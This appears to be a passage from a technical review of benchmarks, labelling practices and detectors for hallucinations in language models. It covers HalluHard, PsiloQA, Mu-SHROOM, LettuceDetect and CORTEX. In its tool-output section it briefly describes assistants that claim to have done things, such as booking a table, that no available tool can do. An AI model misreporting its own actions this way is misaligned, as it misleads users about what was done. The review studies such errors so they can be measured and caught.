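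The same trade-off appears in newer models. In the system card (the developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination.

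Some developers now separate the two kinds of error. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" separately. But system cards are hard to compare across companies. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in its GPT-6 Astra card how it ran its evaluations.

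### Questions about things that do not exist

Besides the task with mixed-up names of species and medicines described earlier, HalluLens has a companion task with made-up names of businesses, events and products. Bang and colleagues had language models invent them and used a web search to confirm that nothing had those names.

GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the invented ones, probably because the mixed names consist of real words and look familiar. Averaged over both sets, the rate was 7% for Llama-3.1-405B and 86% for Mistral-7B. Most of the models with low rates also refused many answerable questions.

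Real but obscure things may be a harder test than made-up ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about made-up artworks and research papers, and about real artworks by little-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about the made-up items but guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess. If so, a model that declines questions about made-up items could still be unreliable on rare facts.

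### Long answers

Long closed-book answers contain many claims, so researchers usually report the share that fail. In the long-form task from HalluLens, Wikipedia supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of those from Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the 13 models on this measure. The automatic judgements matched human ones in only 77% of cases, so small differences between models are unreliable.

HalluHard, published in February 2026, has much harder questions. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model play a user who asks two follow-up questions. For programming, they judged whole answers. In the other three areas, the tested model had to cite a source for each claim, and they checked claims individually. A claim fails if the cited work doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong (a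 reference failure), or if the work doesn't support what the model attributes to it (a content failure).

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Search helped most with references. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%, so the model usually cited a real paper but misreported its contents. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where its rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

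These rates don't predict how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the questions deliberately target niche material and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. On LongFact, an older set of questions about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without web search. Models hallucinate more in multi-turn conversations because they build on their own mistakes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

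The same caution applies to *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark with slightly newer models. Its hard subset has 12 settings, and in each one at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time. On this subset, o3 had the lowest average rate (15.5%) despite doing badly on FACTS Grounding, followed by o3-mini (17.0%) and GPT-5.5 (17.1%).

### Tool output and code

Many assistants call a tool, such as a search engine or a currency converter, and then write a reply using the tool's output as the source. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) collected 48,741 such exchanges in *ToolHACE* and sorted the faulty replies into four classes. In "answer mismatch", the reply contradicts the source, and in "overgeneration", it adds something the source doesn't support. In "missing tool", it claims to have done, or offers to do, something that no available tool can do, such as booking a table.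 In "undergeneration", it leaves out something the user asked for.

Ivanov and colleagues made much of this dataset by editing correct exchanges. One method deletes a field from the tool's output, so the unchanged reply goes from faithful to containing an unsupported addition. Editing can also leave patterns that reveal which replies are hallucinated. In an early version, 99% of the "missing tool" replies ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have learned to flag that phrase. Ivanov and colleagues rewrote these endings.

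The study also gave 2,500 exchanges to four small open models to see what they do unprompted, and had language models judge the 9,163 usable replies. The judges confirmed 2,155 as faulty, or about 24%. The true figure may be higher, because a third judge reviewed only 15% of the cases where the first two disagreed. Of the faulty replies, 33% left something out, 30% contained unsupported additions, 23% claimed a missing tool and 14% contradicted the output. Additions outnumbered contradictions by about two to one, the same pattern as in RAGTruth.

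Code must be checked against several references at once. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) checks an assistant's code against the user's request, the project's existing files and the libraries it uses. A wrong value or condition is labelled a contradiction, and behaviour that nobody requested is labelled an unsupported addition. Both are mostly errors relative to the request. A third class, the fabricated reference, covers methods and arguments that don't exist in the project or its libraries. In a call to `torch.cuda.set_active_device`, for example, only `set_active_device` gets this label because the rest of the name is correct.

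A detector given too little of a software project will flag real functions as fabricated. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions and library documentation to each example. Their collection has 74,285 new examples from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. They had language models insert errors into about half of the examples, so the collection can't show how often models make such errors on their own.

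For the programming part of HalluHard, Fan and colleagues measured fabricated references by counting answers that install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Without web search, the rate of such answers was 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 32.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 71.0% for the small GPT-5-nano. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages.

### Errors that fit neither kind

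An answer can fail by omitting something, but a token-level detector then has no token to flag. A statement such as "I have booked your table" is also hard to check, because only a record of which tools ran can show whether it is true, not a document or an encyclopedia.

Faulty reasoning is the most disputed case. Suppose a document gives a company's revenue as 40 million in one quarter and 25 million in the next, and the answer puts the total at 75 million. Maynez and colleagues treat anything that follows from a document as supported, so by their rule the document supports 65 million, and 75 million is unfaithful as well as false. The model copied both figures correctly and lacked no fact, but it added them wrongly. Fan and colleagues don't count such errors as hallucinations because they reflect a different ability. Huang and colleagues count them as faithfulness hallucinations, and the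 detector from Min and colleagues flags them in maths solutions.

Annotators also have to decide where such an error ends. If the answer then divides the 75 million by two and reports an average of 37.5 million per quarter, the division is correct but the result is wrong. An annotator who marks faulty steps would flag only "75", while one who marks false statements would also flag "37.5".

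## How are the tokens labelled, and how reliable are the labels?

An annotator's job depends on whether there is a source document. If there is, the annotator reads it and marks the words in the answer that the document doesn't support, using no other information. The RAGTruth annotators worked this way.

To label a closed-book answer, the annotator must first find evidence. This requires a search that can find the right page, a date (because the right answer can change), and a rule for claims on which the search finds nothing. Belikova and Rykov allow a claim to be supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to the evidence. Many token labels have only two values, so whoever builds the dataset must decide how to handle undetermined claims.

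Two multilingual datasets, Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, avoid part of this difficulty. In both, a question comes from a Wikipedia page, models answer it without seeing the page, and a person or a stronger model that can see the page marks the errors.

### Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM comes from SemEval-2025 Task 3, a research competition in which teams built systems to mark hallucinated spans in 14 languages. *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Chandler, Abburi and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,902 test answers, ranging from 99 in Basque to 154 in English per language, and 507 labelled training answers in ten of the languages.

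*Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They picked 200 Wikipedia pages, wrote a question about each and had language models answer without the page. They then selected fluent answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so the dataset can't show how often models hallucinate. Annotators marked the hallucinated spans and could check any Wikipedia page, not only the original one.

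Each stretch of text has two labels. The soft label is the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated, and the hard label is 1 if a majority did. In one English item, a model answers "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011." The soft label is 0.55 for "2011" and 0.09 for "debuted in", which corresponds to six and one of eleven annotators. His first mixtape came out in 2012 but he started on it in 2011, so it isn't obvious who was right. The hard label for "2011" is 1, but it would be 0 if one of the six had not marked it. Someone who uses only the hard labels can't distinguish this token from one that all eleven annotators marked.

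### PsiloQA

PsiloQA is far larger, because GPT-4o did most of the work. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of increasing difficulty, each with a reference answer.
2. Other models, 24 in all, answer the questions from parametric knowledge.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and puts tags around the words that don't agree with them.
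4. Filters remove samples with broken tags, refusals, questions that ask for an opinion and questions that make no sense without the passage. This step discarded 6,575 samples.

One passage, for example, gives the dates of the lithographer Lillian Richter as 1915–2000. Asked when she was born, a model answered 1932.

The resulting dataset has 63,792 training samples and 2,897 test samples in the same 14 languages as Mu-SHROOM. Nearly 23,000 samples are in English, but only about 1,500 are in German. Labelling with GPT-4o cost about $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is less than a tenth the size of this dataset, cost around $3,000.

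To check GPT-4o's labels, three annotators with master's degrees marked 100 English test answers. Agreement was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both parties marked divided by the number either marked. Pairs of annotators had an average IoU of 76.8%, and GPT-4o had an IoU of 71.0% with the annotators' combined marks. In English, GPT-4o therefore agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, but the check didn't cover the other 13 languages.

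But the annotators followed the same general instructions as GPT-4o, so the check can't reveal a problem with the instructions. The instructions define an inconsistency as something on the topic of the question that contradicts the passage or "introduces new information", so a true detail that the passage omits counts as a hallucination. PsiloQA therefore labels text as unfaithful to a passage that the answering model never saw, which is only a stand-in for labelling it as non-factual. The difference hardly matters when the whole answer is a birth year, but it could matter a good deal in a long answer.

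### Claims on which the evidence is insufficient

Suppose a model had replied, "Lillian Richter was born in 1932 and trained in Chicago." (The reply is invented.) The passage contradicts the year but contains nothing about her training, so the verdict on "Chicago" is "insufficient evidence". A dataset builder can treat that verdict in at least three ways:

| Rule for insufficient evidence | Label of "1932" | Label of "Chicago" |
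|---|---|---|
| Count the token as hallucinated | 1 | 1 |
| Count the token as sound | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the token out of the scoring | 1 | none |

One detector might flag only "1932", while a stricter one flags both "1932" and "Chicago". If the builder counts insufficient evidence as hallucinated, the stricter detector is perfect and the other has a recall of 0.5. If the builder counts it as sound, the first detector is perfect and the stricter one has a precision of 0.5. If the builder leaves "Chicago" out, the two detectors score the same.

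The label can also change if the annotator searches longer. If they find an exhibition catalogue that confirms the Chicago training, "Chicago" is labelled factual under every rule. Counting insufficient evidence as hallucination therefore mislabels true statements most often when they concern obscure subjects, where a quick search is most likely to fail.

Existing datasets differ in how they label statements that the reference text neither supports nor contradicts. Belikova and Rykov list FActScore, which has only the labels "supported" and "unsupported", and ANAH, which separates contradictory statements from unverifiable ones and has another category for sentences with no checkable fact. PsiloQA combines two of the rules in the table by instructing GPT-4o to mark new information as hallucinated if it bears on the question, but to leave it unmarked if it is off topic and doesn't contradict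 the passage. Dataset builders who use web searches to label names and dates must also decide how to label those that the searches neither confirm nor contradict.

### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

The labels are only half of a dataset. The other half is the errors, and Belikova and Rykov sort these by how they arose:

- Natural errors come from a model doing its ordinary task, as in RAGTruth.
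- Elicited errors (Belikova and Rykov call them "semi-natural") also come from a model, but under conditions that someone chose in order to cause mistakes. In PsiloQA, the condition is the missing passage.
- Synthetic errors are ones that someone put in deliberately, by editing a correct text or by asking a model to write a wrong one.

Elicited errors are real, but they are far more frequent than in ordinary use. About 50,000 PsiloQA samples have exactly one hallucinated span and only 14,000 have none. In the same study, Rykov and colleagues tested three measures of the answering model's uncertainty, tuned a threshold for each, and got the same IoU on English answers, 45.69%, with all three. The most likely explanation is that each threshold flagged the entire answer. If so, hallucinated text makes up nearly half of the average English answer in the test set, compared with under one token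 in twenty in RAGTruth. A threshold that suits PsiloQA would then produce many false alarms on ordinary RAG answers.

Synthetic errors take almost no work to label, because the dataset's builder knows which words changed. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, traces the method to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2021 corrupted good sentences and had a language model reconstruct them. The resulting sentences were fluent but had the wrong meaning. Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that real translation hallucinations are fundamentally different, because the output gets stuck repeating itself or has little or nothing to do with the original.

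Training also rewards a detector for using anything that separates edited text from unedited text. That may be an error, but it may also be an odd word choice, a change of style where the edit begins, or a stock ending like the "Would you like" questions that Ivanov and colleagues had to remove from their tool-use data. Testing the detector on more data from the same procedure won't reveal that it relies on these other cues, because the test data contain them too.

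Changing the model that inserts the errors can help reveal such shortcuts. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors from two other models. Token-level F1 changed by at most 0.02, so the detectors had probably not just learned Qwen's style. However, the other models followed the same construction procedure, so the detectors could still have relied on artefacts of that procedure.

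Real errors are a better test than synthetic ones. Human annotators found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real conference reviews, and a detector trained only on synthetic errors caught all 20. This is encouraging, but 20 is a small sample and the false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector also wrongly flagged about 250 reviews, more than 12 for each real hallucination.

Training data also transfer better when they closely resemble the test data. Rykov and colleagues trained the same small model, mmBERT, separately on English PsiloQA and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. On English Mu-SHROOM, the PsiloQA version had an IoU of 58.5% and the RAGTruth version 40.3%. On FAVA-Bench, which contains synthetic errors, both scored only about 14%. PsiloQA's advantage on Mu-SHROOM may come from its size, but it also uses the same answering models as Mu-SHROOM and, like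 Mu-SHROOM, withholds the page from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Where does a span end?

Annotators who agree that a claim is false may still mark different words. Mu-SHROOM keeps every annotator's spans, so this disagreement can be measured. Belikova and Rykov analysed the 154 English test answers, which have 1,665 sets of spans, or about eleven per answer. They treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's spans against two references built from the other annotators' spans. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union contains every character that at least one of them marked.

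| Metric | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Exact-span F1 counts a span as correct only when its start and end both match. The union extends each span to the widest boundaries any annotator chose, so a single annotator's spans almost never match it exactly. Character F1 gives partial credit for overlap and falls much less.

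Annotators disagree about more than span boundaries. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations. In 22.3% of the pairs, the annotators marked the same number of spans and one set lay inside the other, so they disagreed only about width. The other pairs differed in some further way, such as by overlapping only partly or by marking different errors.

On this dataset, a person gets an exact-span F1 of about 0.3, so a detector with that score is doing about as well as a person. Chandler and colleagues report that the best English system in the competition had an IoU of 0.651, higher than the 0.561 of a single annotator against the majority. The two calculations aren't identical, and the system may only be better than a person at predicting what a group of people will, on average, mark as an error, rather than at finding errors. With 154 answers and labels this inconsistent,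 a lead of a point or two is very little evidence that one detector is better than another.

The three PsiloQA annotators agreed more closely, with an average IoU of 76.8%. They labelled different answers, and agreement was calculated differently, but having the passage and a reference answer probably helped.

### A metric that forgives narrow spans

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1 for cases where the detector finds the right error but marks fewer words than the annotator. It is the harmonic mean of two shares:

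- P_cov = predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span ÷ all predicted spans
- R_cov = reference spans that contain at least one predicted span ÷ all reference spans

Suppose the annotator in the earlier railway-bridge example marked "four railway lines". A detector that marks only "four" gets a Span Coverage F1 of 1, while one that marks "carries four railway lines" gets 0 because its span extends beyond the annotated one. Character IoU reverses the ranking, giving the narrow span 4/18 = 0.22 and the wide one 18/26 = 0.69. Someone reading the highlighted answer would probably be content with either span.

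The new metric, Span Coverage F1, ignores how much of each error the detector marks. Belikova and Rykov tested an artificial detector that marked one character inside each reference span. It covered 3.1% of the hallucinated characters but scored a perfect 1.000 on Span Coverage F1, compared with 0.031 on character IoU. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap, which accounts for this.

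### Correcting the answer instead of marking it

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the labels themselves. They had noticed odd annotations in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM. One covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer", and the claim it marked was true. So they asked 40 people to correct the answers in a word processor that tracked changes, and counted every deleted token as hallucinated. Four people corrected each of the 150 test answers; two checked facts with Google and two with GPT-4o.

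They measured agreement token by token. If k of n people delete a token, the agreement is

a = 1 − k(n − k) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2),

which is the share of pairs of people who treated the token the same way. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original span labels. The second figure is suspiciously low, since people who flipped a coin for each token would average 0.5, so the true gap may be smaller.

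Rewriting also produced more labels that everyone agreed on. The average answer had 157 tokens that all the rewriters deleted, but only 30 that all the original annotators marked. Part of that difference arises because four people reach unanimity more easily than the original groups of up to six. At a threshold of half the annotators, the averages were 269 tokens for rewriting and 195 for the original annotation.

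Whether people used Google or GPT-4o made no significant difference, but their background mattered. Participants from outside computer science deleted about a quarter more tokens than the computer scientists. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the participants from outside computer science had studied humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art. If so, labels depend on what annotators already know, even when they can look things up.

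Deleted text is also not always false. One answer gives David Sandberg's first film as *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and adds that the film won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant put in the correct film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize, which no longer applied. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but every token in the deleted sentence counts as hallucinated.

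## How can a detector check an answer against a supplied source?

A source-checking detector looks for content in an answer that is unfaithful to the supplied source. Some detectors compare the answer with the source directly, while others examine a language model's activations as it processes both texts. Papers on these detectors use conflicting labels for unfaithful content. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) calls it "extrinsic", while *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) calls it "intrinsic".

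### Checking one claim at a time

An entailment checker takes the source and a single claim, and estimates whether the source supports the claim. A large language model can do this with a suitable prompt, but checking every claim in an answer takes many calls. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a much smaller checker with 770 million parameters. GPT-4 generated its training data, using a structured procedure to produce realistic claims with hard-to-spot factual errors. Training on these examples teaches the checker to verify each fact in a claim and to combine facts from different sentences of the source. The checker matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark that merges several earlier datasets, at about 1/400 of the cost.

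The checker gives a verdict on a claim, so producing token labels requires deciding which words the verdict applies to. In the earlier railway-bridge example, the answer is "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries four railway lines", but the bridge has two lines according to the source, so the claim "The bridge carries four railway lines" fails. The simplest rule is to flag all six tokens that express this claim, but only three of them are labelled 1, so precision is 0.50. The rule also flags "The bridge", which is part of the claim about 1931 that passed. Checking smaller statements, as the Enoki system does, narrows the flagged text, but each extra statement requires another run of the checker.

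Checking short pieces of text instead of claims doesn't work well either. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an entailment model trained on about 731,000 annotated examples. On spans with known boundaries, the model's AUROC was 0.77 for news summaries and 0.59 for answers to questions. On windows of eight tokens, it was 0.57 for summaries and 0.62 for answers. A likely reason is that eight tokens rarely make a complete claim. For example, "opened in 1931 and carries four railway lines" has no subject.

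### Labelling every token in one pass

LettuceDetect skips the claims and scores each token of the answer directly. Kovács and Recski built it on ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that computes each token's hidden state from the text on both sides of it and doesn't generate text. It works in four steps:

1. Join the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, with markers between the parts.
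2. Run the encoder once. Attention lets each answer token draw on any part of the source.
3. Convert each answer token's hidden state into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. Flag the tokens above 0.5 and join neighbouring ones into spans.

Kovács and Recski trained their detector on the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth. They merged the dataset's four types of hallucination into one, so the detector doesn't distinguish contradictions from unsupported additions. They chose ModernBERT for its longer context window, since the original BERT reads at most 512 tokens, while the average RAGTruth example has 801 and the longest has 2,632.

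The larger of LettuceDetect's two versions has 396 million parameters, and Kovács and Recski report that it processes 30 to 60 examples per second on a single GPU. Its F1 for whole answers was 79.2%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo and 83.9% for RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Its F1 for spans, scored by overlapping characters, was 58.9%, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo found more of the hallucinated text (61% against 54%), but only 18% of the text it flagged was hallucinated, compared with 65% for LettuceDetect.

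In the 2026 successor to LettuceDetect, Kovács and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small generative model, to list the hallucinated spans and name their types. They trained it on RAGTruth, PsiloQA and their own collection of inserted errors. The model's span F1 was 87% on software documentation and 82% on Wikipedia pages, where the errors are synthetic, but 57% on RAGTruth. Its span F1 on RAGTruth is no better than the original LettuceDetect's, although its whole-answer F1 rose to 81.8%. Part of the gap between the datasets probably comes from the labels, because only the inserted errors have exact boundaries.

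A token classifier's score doesn't show which part of the source it depends on, so readers have to find the relevant passage themselves. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) addresses this by training ModernBERT to align phrases in the answer with evidence in the source. The training hides 15% of the answer's tokens, and favours hallucinated phrases because they are rare.

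### Measuring attention to the source

Chuang and colleagues didn't compare the texts at all. They guessed that when a model makes something up, it attends less to the source and more to what it has already written. A language model has many attention heads, and each one distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. For each head, at each step, they compute a *lookback ratio*:

A(source) = attention on the source ÷ number of source tokens

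A(answer) = attention on the answer so far ÷ number of answer tokens so far

lookback ratio = A(source) ÷ (A(source) + A(answer))

Suppose the source has 200 tokens, the model has written 20, and an attention head puts 0.6 of its attention on the source and 0.4 on the answer. The average attention per token is 0.6 ÷ 200 = 0.003 for the source and 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.02) = 0.13. If the head instead puts 0.9 on the source and 0.1 on the answer, the ratio rises to 0.47.

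A head can therefore give most of its attention to the source and still have a low ratio, as the head at 0.13 did. The ratio also changes with the length of the answer. The same split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.43 once the model has written 100 tokens. *LEMON* (2026) still uses these features. At the first token there is no earlier answer text, so it sets A(answer) to zero, which makes the ratio 1 in every head.

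Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span and feed the averages to a logistic regression, the same simple formula as the probe described earlier. For training data, they had Llama-2-7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the hallucinated parts. The detector adds little computation because the model already computes its attention weights.

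On spans with known boundaries, the attention-based lookback ratio had an AUROC of 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summaries. On eight-token windows, which are closer to real use, it had 0.87 and 0.85. A probe on the model's hidden states did better on the same windows, with 0.97 and 0.95. Chuang and colleagues favor the lookback ratio mainly because it held up better on tasks missing from the training data.

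Chuang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the ratio. A model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so the ratio at that step is the same whether the model writes "two" or "four", and the choice affects the ratio only at later steps. To steer a model with their detector, they therefore had to generate eight continuations of eight tokens each and keep the one with the best score. On BBC articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%.

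### Separating the source from parametric knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures two influences on each token. The method relies on the structure of a layer, in which attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network then processes each hidden state. Earlier research suggests that these feed-forward networks store much of a model's parametric knowledge.

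- The *external context score* measures how close a new token is to the text the model attended to. For each head, take the 10% of source tokens with the most attention, average their hidden states from the last layer, and compute the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's hidden state. A higher value means they are more alike.
- The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. Convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before the network and again just after it, and compute the difference between the two distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are identical).

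A token's hallucination score is the weighted sum of its parametric knowledge scores minus the weighted sum of its external context scores. The sums include only the layers and heads whose scores correlate best with hallucination. A regression on labelled answers sets the weights.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher external context scores on sound answers than on hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers had higher parametric knowledge scores, especially in the later layers. Sun and colleagues found that disturbing the relevant attention heads and feed-forward networks affected the model's predictions on sound answers far more than disturbing other parts did.

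They concluded that the heads sometimes miss the right passage, but more often the heads attend to it and the model loses the information later in the computation. This is a problem for any detector that uses attention alone, because attention can look normal when the answer is wrong.

Sun and colleagues score each token, but they average the scores over the answer and report results only for whole answers. On RAGTruth, the token version had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models, compared with 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the best competing method on each. The explanation of how hallucinations arise is more impressive than the gain in detection. A follow-up, *SEReDeEP* (2025), adds semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's possible outputs differ in meaning.

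Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, work backwards from each generated token to calculate how much every earlier token contributed to it, then add up these contributions over fragments of text. They found that hallucinated fragments depended more on earlier parts of the answer and less on the source. A small text-alignment model then takes each fragment, together with the fragments that contributed most to it, and classifies it as hallucinated or not.

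The F1 for whole answers was 76.6% for Llama-7B and 81.8% for Llama-13B, about three and six points above the previous best method. However, the tracing needs a gradient computation for every generated token, which Hu and colleagues name as the main drawback.

### Using a second model as an observer

These methods need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which companies don't expose for closed models such as GPT-5. O'Neill and colleagues instead give the source and the answer to a separate open model, the observer, and train a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop. The detector therefore needs one pass through the observer and no information about where the text came from. It judges only the last sentence and doesn't score individual tokens.

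The probe had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries when Gemma-2-9B was the observer. It would probably score lower in ordinary use, because GPT-4.1 models wrote both the sound and the hallucinated sentences as instructed, and the probe may have learned differences between the two kinds of instruction.

O'Neill and colleagues also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which the hallucinated endings are logically impossible, such as a bald character going for a haircut. F1 fell to 0.75 on these stories, or 0.84 with the largest observer. Lookback Lens features, computed from the observer's attention, scored 0.48. If half of the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every ending would score 0.67.

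The probe seems to measure partly whether text repeats what came before, and not only whether it is faithful. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it rated least hallucinated were full of repetition. When they pushed a model's activations towards the "faithful" end during summarisation, 84% of the summaries became repetitive, and 35% still contained hallucinations. Checking for repetition would help detect invented details in news summaries, but would help much less with a contradiction that reuses words from the source.

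CORTEX, from Furumai and colleagues, also uses an open model to examine another model's answer, but it scores every token. The open model reads the answer twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. For each answer token i, CORTEX subtracts one hidden state from the other:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with source) − hᵢ(without source)

The idea is that the source should change the hidden states of supported tokens more consistently than those of hallucinated tokens.

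However, a token can depend on the source indirectly. If an answer states that the bridge has two lines and then concludes that two trains can cross at once, the conclusion depends mainly on the earlier part of the answer. CORTEX therefore computes a second quantity:

cᵢ = Δᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼΔⱼ

Here the sum runs over the earlier answer tokens j, and aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. The remainder is the part of the change that earlier answer tokens don't account for. A small neural network turns Δᵢ and cᵢ into a score. Furumai and colleagues trained it on 4,530 RAGTruth answers to questions, and its token-level AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 with each of three open models.

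Hallucinated tokens come in runs, so a final step smooths the scores. This step sets the chance that neighbouring tokens share a label at 99.3%, and recalculates each token's hallucination probability from all the raw scores in the answer. With Qwen3-8B as the open model, average precision was 0.47 with Δ alone, 0.53 after adding c and 0.59 after smoothing.

Smoothing improves the ranking of tokens, but it can also make short errors disappear. Applying the formula to the ten scores in the railway-bridge example changes the five highest as follows:

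| Token | 1931 | carries | four | railway | lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Smoothed score | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After smoothing, the three hallucinated tokens score higher than all the others, so AUROC rises from 0.90 to 1. But no token reaches 0.5, so a detector that keeps that threshold would miss the error. The smoothing assumes a 99.3% chance that each token has the same label as the one before it. That implies runs of about 140 tokens, while hallucinated spans in RAGTruth average about 11. Three moderately high scores aren't enough to overcome that assumption, so this kind of smoothing requires a new threshold.

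CORTEX requires two passes through a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and access to that model's attention weights. It also needs training answers with detailed labels, which are scarce.

### Reasoning before marking spans

A detector can also write out its checks before it lists the hallucinated spans. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tried this in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* by prompting Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning did not improve the results of a single attempt, but it helped a great deal when they sampled many attempts and kept the best one. The model could sometimes find the right spans by reasoning, so they used reinforcement learning to make it do so more reliably.

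For each RAGTruth example, the model makes a group of attempts. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is clean and the model flags nothing. Otherwise, the reward is the F1 between the flagged spans and the annotators' spans. Training then strengthens attempts according to their *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

This reward made the model too cautious about flagging words. On a clean answer, the model could get the full reward by returning an empty list, but on a hallucinated answer it had to find the right words. Training therefore pushed it towards flagging nothing, which lowered recall while precision stayed high.

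Reducing the reward for clean answers doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for clean answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and F1 from 54.2% to 55.9%.

The next table compares span F1 on RAGTruth. The last column is the unweighted average of the three tasks, so LettuceDetect's figure there differs from the pooled 58.9% given above.

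| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 42.2 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| LettuceDetect, 396M | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned without reasoning | 53.9 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason | 56.4 | 60.4 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to reason | 54.8 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 58.3 |

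Su and colleagues show convincingly that general reasoning ability isn't enough. GPT-5 found 71% of the hallucinated text, but only 30% of what it flagged was hallucinated. Their comparison omits LettuceDetect, whose average score is slightly higher than that of their 7-billion-parameter model, even though their model is almost 18 times as large. Kovács and Recski wrote their own scoring code for LettuceDetect, so a difference of a point or two means little. The larger differences are probably real. LettuceDetect scores about ten points higher than the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on question answering and 13 points lower on summaries. Reasoning also takes more computation, since the detector has to generate a passage of text for every answer it checks.

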